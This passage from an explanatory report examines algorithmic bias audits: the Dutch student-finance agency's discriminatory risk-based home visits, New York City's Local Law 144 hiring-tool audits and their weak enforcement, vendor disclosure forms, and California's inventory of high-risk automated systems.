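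Three of the four measures also depend on investigators' judgement of who warranted investigation, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If investigators were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes. The fourth measure, the share of applicants flagged, avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the flags were right.

### Who received a home visit?

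Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO looked for students who claimed a grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It gave each recipient a risk score based on their type of course, their age and the distance between their registered address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents received higher scores. Officials then chose from the scored list whom to investigate with a home visit.

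In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had represented in these cases, and learned that 367 of 376 had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an audit from the foundation Algorithm Audit. The resulting report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found no sign that DUO had ever checked whether some groups were more likely to get high scores. But the auditors couldn't yet measure the effect on students with a migration background, because they had no data on origin.

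The national statistics office later supplied totals based on where students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow the students through each stage. The table shows the results for 2014. "Non-European background" means that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
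|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

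The score never used ethnicity, but two of the three facts it did use, education level and distance from the parents' home, acted as proxies for it. In the lowest level of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students who lived near their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background. Age partly offset this, because students with a non-European background tended to be older, and older students got lower scores.

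The officials' choices then widened the gap. Among students with a high-risk rating, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but the instructions they followed may have contributed to the gap, for example by ruling out visits to student housing.

Auditors need to look beyond the score, because an audit that checked only the high-risk ratings could have missed the problem in 2019. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely), partly because the score put many of them in an "unknown" category when DUO had no address for their parents. They were still 3.6 times as likely to be selected.

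### Did the checks find more misuse?

DUO's process found misuse much more often than random selection did. Among students picked at random, DUO found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. Among those selected using the score and officials' judgment, it found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. But the random samples gave too little support for using age or type of course in the score, and only some of the distance categories had a consistent link with misuse.

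The 2014 figures show the same conflict as Amsterdam's. They imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. Among students selected for a visit, those with a non-European background were therefore less likely to be visited needlessly, but among all grant recipients they were far more likely to be.

The higher rate doesn't prove that these students misused the grant more often. An internal briefing, Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), gave the education minister three possible explanations: the skewed selection at earlier stages, bias during the visits, or a real difference in misuse. Random checks could help distinguish between these, but the 2014 sample had only 387 students. A misuse rate of 3.6% means about 14 cases, too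 few to compare groups reliably.

### Looking for bias without data on ethnicity

Many organisations don't hold data on ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts collecting it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used DUO's records to test a tool that searches for badly treated groups without using ethnicity data.

The tool starts with everyone in one group. It splits the group whose outcomes vary most and repeats this until another split would make the groups too small. The researchers then test the differences on records they set aside at the start, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance patterns for bias.

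The tool divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups. In the worst-treated group, 50% of students had a high-risk rating, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. Using the national totals, Holstege and colleagues estimated that 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

This was a fairly easy test. The tool grouped students by the same three facts that DUO used to calculate the score, so it was almost certain to find groups with different scores. The researchers still needed the national statistics to show that the differences were related to migration background. As they acknowledge, the tool can help auditors decide where to look, but it can't establish discrimination on its own.

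### What does a group result mean for one person?

If 1,000 women in Barcelona were each matched to one mid-salary job, analysts would shortlist about 74 of them at the women's rate in the audit, and about 95 at the men's rate. The gap accounts for about 20 of the 926 women who weren't shortlisted, but the audit can't show which 20. A woman who wants to know why she wasn't shortlisted needs the reasons in her own case, which the agency doesn't record.

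Investigations of DUO had the same limit. PwC, a consultancy working for the education ministry, examined DUO's checks but didn't assess individual accusations, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*.

A finding about a group can still help an individual in court. In October 2024 a Dutch court annulled DUO's decision against one student. According to the education minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the court ruled that the discriminatory selection made the evidence from her check unlawful, and DUO had no other evidence. The court didn't decide whether she had lived at the address she gave.

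The Dutch data protection authority found in November 2024 that DUO's use of the algorithm had violated the GDPR, DataGuidance reports. That month, the government decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. More than 10,000 students were eligible for a share of €61 million, according to Linda's *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. A ministry document published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) notes that the government could no longer establish whether a grant had been lawful.

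DUO began the repayments in September 2025, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports that the government has also set aside €80 million to compensate students with up to €2,000 each. In a proposal to parliament, *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), Boomsma accepted that people wrongly accused of fraud deserve compensation but objected to the plan to pay students who had received fines.

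The objection has some merit, because the visits in 2014 found misuse in 1,240 cases and some of those findings were presumably correct. But the government can no longer reliably tell the correct findings from the mistaken ones, and requiring each student to prove where they had lived up to 14 years earlier would burden those who had done nothing wrong.

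## Do audit and disclosure rules work in practice?

The audits in Barcelona and Amsterdam and at the Dutch student-finance agency relied on the organisations' cooperation. Some governments now require audits or disclosure by law, with poor results so far. New York City's law has produced few audits, many of them uninformative. California's agencies once reported no high-risk systems when they were using several.

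### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers and employment agencies in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one.

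The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio (the law's "impact ratio") for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

An audit that compares the shares of men and women scoring above the median can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.43.

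The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The biggest loophole is the definition of a tool. Under the city's rules, software counts as a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could buy the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition.

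### The 5% and 96% figures

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found, Wright and colleagues counted 18 employers with a published audit (5%) and 13 with a notice to candidates (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

Outsiders can't work out a compliance rate from this figure, because an employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

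The researchers drew the sample mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates and from large providers of internships, but they added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. That probably made the 5% higher than it would be for New York employers in general.

About 98% of the impact ratios in the published audit reports were at least 0.8, the American rule-of-thumb threshold for adverse impact. The researchers counted 386 ratios in 13 different reports, and nine were below 0.8. The paper states that 96% of the reports had ratios above 0.8, but no whole number out of 13 comes to 96%. Neither figure is a pass rate, because the audits have no pass mark.

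For a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks much less favourable than the earlier result, but the two are compatible. Wright and colleagues' reports had about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of all ratios were low and were spread randomly across reports, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

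### What the published audits leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors exclude them from the ratios. In 83% of the audits, some of this information was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference it could make. If $n$ applicants are known to belong to a group, $s$ of them were selected, and $x$ other applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate $r$ could lie anywhere in the range

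$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

For example, suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and half of the applicants in the group with the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If 50 more applicants didn't state their race, the true ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2.

Where audits disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation, which assumes the worst case, that all the missing people belonged to one group. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

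Some audits provide little information about real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data from its own applicants. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

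The summaries are also hard to find and use. Cornell's students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, spent hundreds of hours finding the 116 audits. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for any tool still in use.

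### One problem or seventeen?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

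The department had a formal workbook for such checks and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. It relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

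Even the 17 problems the comptroller found are probably an undercount, because all 32 companies reviewed had published something. An employer that used a tool and published nothing wouldn't have been included.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from it. At the start of 2026, an employer that published nothing still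 faced little risk unless a candidate complained, which candidates had no reason to do if they never got a notice.

### Vendors describe their own products

Public buyers often ask for disclosure before they choose a system. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, has a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each form on four subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information).

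Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, seven forms gave substantive information, 10 got the middle score and 22 got the lowest. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and most of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number that buyers couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, because they didn't describe the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products. A housing agency choosing an assistant to write refusal letters would learn from most of these forms what the assistant does, but not how often its letters are wrong.

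The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also fear that competitors will read the forms, either in the register or through a public records request. Some vendors can't answer because they build on another company's language model and don't know what data it was trained on.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as a way to start a conversation than as a way to vet a product. They volunteered with the coalition and had reason to hope the form would succeed, which makes the low scores they report more convincing. Their evidence that the form helps start conversations is weaker, because it comes from interviews with vendors and officials, and the study didn't follow purchases to see whether buyers eventually got the missing facts.

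### California's count goes from zero to six

A 2023 California law requires an annual list of the "high-risk" automated systems that state agencies use or plan to use. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces an official's decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect. For the first list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

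The second list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), contains six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. The table shows the six systems in use and the bias or accuracy checks each entry describes.

| System | What it helps decide | Checks described |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner should join | Outside studies, and tests of whether different staff reach the same score |
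| California Static Risk Assessment | Priority for prison education, and how closely to supervise someone on parole | A university retested the scoring program |
| Parole violation system | How to respond to a violation, and whether to end parole | Tests of its recommendations, and reports on how often staff depart from them |
| Proctorio | Whether a student cheated in an online exam | None |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Whether a student used AI to write an assignment | None |
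| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Which unemployment claimants must supply more information | Internal reviews, and monitoring of false alarms |

At least some of these systems were in use when the agencies reported none. The prison service had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story. The technology department attributes the higher count to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. That can't fully explain the increase, because the department says it interviewed the agencies that had already reported a system. It could remove a system from the list after those meetings, but was unlikely to discover one that an agency had left out. Publicity may also have helped, since CalMatters had questioned the first report when it came out.

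Each agency still decides whether its systems must be reported. Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had reported, with the department's agreement. Some were clearly harmless, such as a tool for general transport research. The law also exempts the courts and the University of California.

The list is still useful because it lets outsiders see gaps. The entry for Turnitin's detector mentions outside studies in which the detector or similar tools wrongly flagged work, especially by non-native English speakers, but describes no test for this at California State University. The entry for the Static Risk Assessment shows that the prison service can't change an automated score. A prisoner who thinks the score is wrong has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

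New York has similar problems with its public inventories. According to City & State (2026), city agencies report their own AI tools, and some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary. The state's list now covers "state agencies" instead of "state entities", but News From The States found that the state hadn't clarified whether bodies like New York's transport authority must report.

### Why bad results stay hidden

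Under Local Law 144, an employer chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and controls the website where the result should appear. Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that stated in its reports whether a tool had "passed", but found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but doesn't prove that they do.

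Hiding a bad result can also cost an employer less than publishing it. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and the employer pays only if the city finds out. If the employer publishes a ratio below 0.8, any rejected candidate's lawyer can use it immediately. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise employers to break the city's law rather than publish evidence for people who might sue under federal law.

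Even an honest employer may not be able to get a good audit. Most employers rent their tools, and the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere. Neither employers nor their auditors can usually see the training data or how the software works, just as nobody in Barcelona could see how the commercial platform ranked candidates.

Publication doesn't oblige anyone to fix problems. Local Law 144 requires no action after a bad result, and California's law requires a list but no remedy. In 2024 Abeba Birhane and colleagues surveyed AI audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms and others, and found that only some led to the accountability they were meant to produce.

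### Would the proposed remedies work?

The best evidence on independent or accredited auditors comes from pollution control rather than AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

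New York could copy the random assignment and the central fund, but the rest would be harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and readings that someone else could repeat, whereas Local Law 144 sets no limit, and auditors can reasonably choose different data. The experiment also tested changing who picks and pays the auditor, which accreditation alone wouldn't change.

**Access written into purchase contracts.** *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each ethical principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause that the buyer can test before accepting the system. For example, a contract could require that staff can overrule any recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. Buyers would also specify who can get an explanation. The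 paper's examples are users, supervisors and auditors, so an agency that copied them would leave out the person who was refused.

Abbasi and colleagues haven't tested the proposal. Queensland's contract for its traffic cameras offers some support, but one well-run contract doesn't show that the clauses were the reason it ran well. A vendor also can't hand over information it doesn't have, whatever the contract says. A buyer can partly get around this by asking for the right to run its own tests instead of asking for documents. The housing agency, for instance, could refuse to pay until the assistant had written accurate letters for 100 old cases with known reasons.

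**Public registers.** A register would have saved researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent looking for New York's audits, and would make it harder for an employer to replace an old audit unnoticed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend one with a standard format and copies of every past version. But a register that relies on voluntary reporting can stay nearly empty, like the Dutch one, and California's first list shows that a legal duty to report isn't enough either. An official with the power to inspect purchasing records would find more than another survey would.

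Bias can change over time, as it did in Amsterdam and Barcelona. Continuous checks could catch changes that an annual audit might miss, particularly if the vendor updates the tool between audits. No trial has compared continuous with annual audits of AI decisions, and more frequent checks won't help if the employer can still keep the results private. They make most sense for a large deployer that already records its decisions, because repeating a comparison of selection rates then takes little extra work.

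### The case against mandatory audits

Audits take time that small organisations may not have. A small employer facing even a fraction of AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours might give up a useful tool. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. Whether that helps candidates depends on what replaces the tools. Human recruiters may be more biased than the software, but employers don't have to audit them, so a law that covers only software could push employers towards unaudited human decisions.

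Critics also expect box-ticking, and there are examples from New York. An auditor can fill in every row of the required table with randomly generated scores and learn nothing about the tool. A tighter standard would prevent this, but companies could game that too. For example, if the law set a pass mark of 0.8, vendors could adjust their tools to reach it at the median without changing the top of the ranking.

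The most serious objection to audit rules is false assurance, because a bad audit can leave people worse informed than no audit. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets said it made companies prove that their software was free from racial and gender bias. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't state how many people were in each group. A candidate who believed either claim might not question a rejection.

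These objections are strong against New York's law as written but weaker against audits in general, since voluntary audits have the same faults and an organisation with something to hide can choose not to commission one. Even this law has made 116 sets of results public, about half with a low ratio that someone could investigate. Wright and colleagues also think the law has made some employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them.

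The city could easily reduce the false assurance, whatever it decides about enforcement. It could ban words like "passed" or "bias-free" from summaries, and require each summary to state at the top how many applicants it left out and how many of the rest had applied to that employer.
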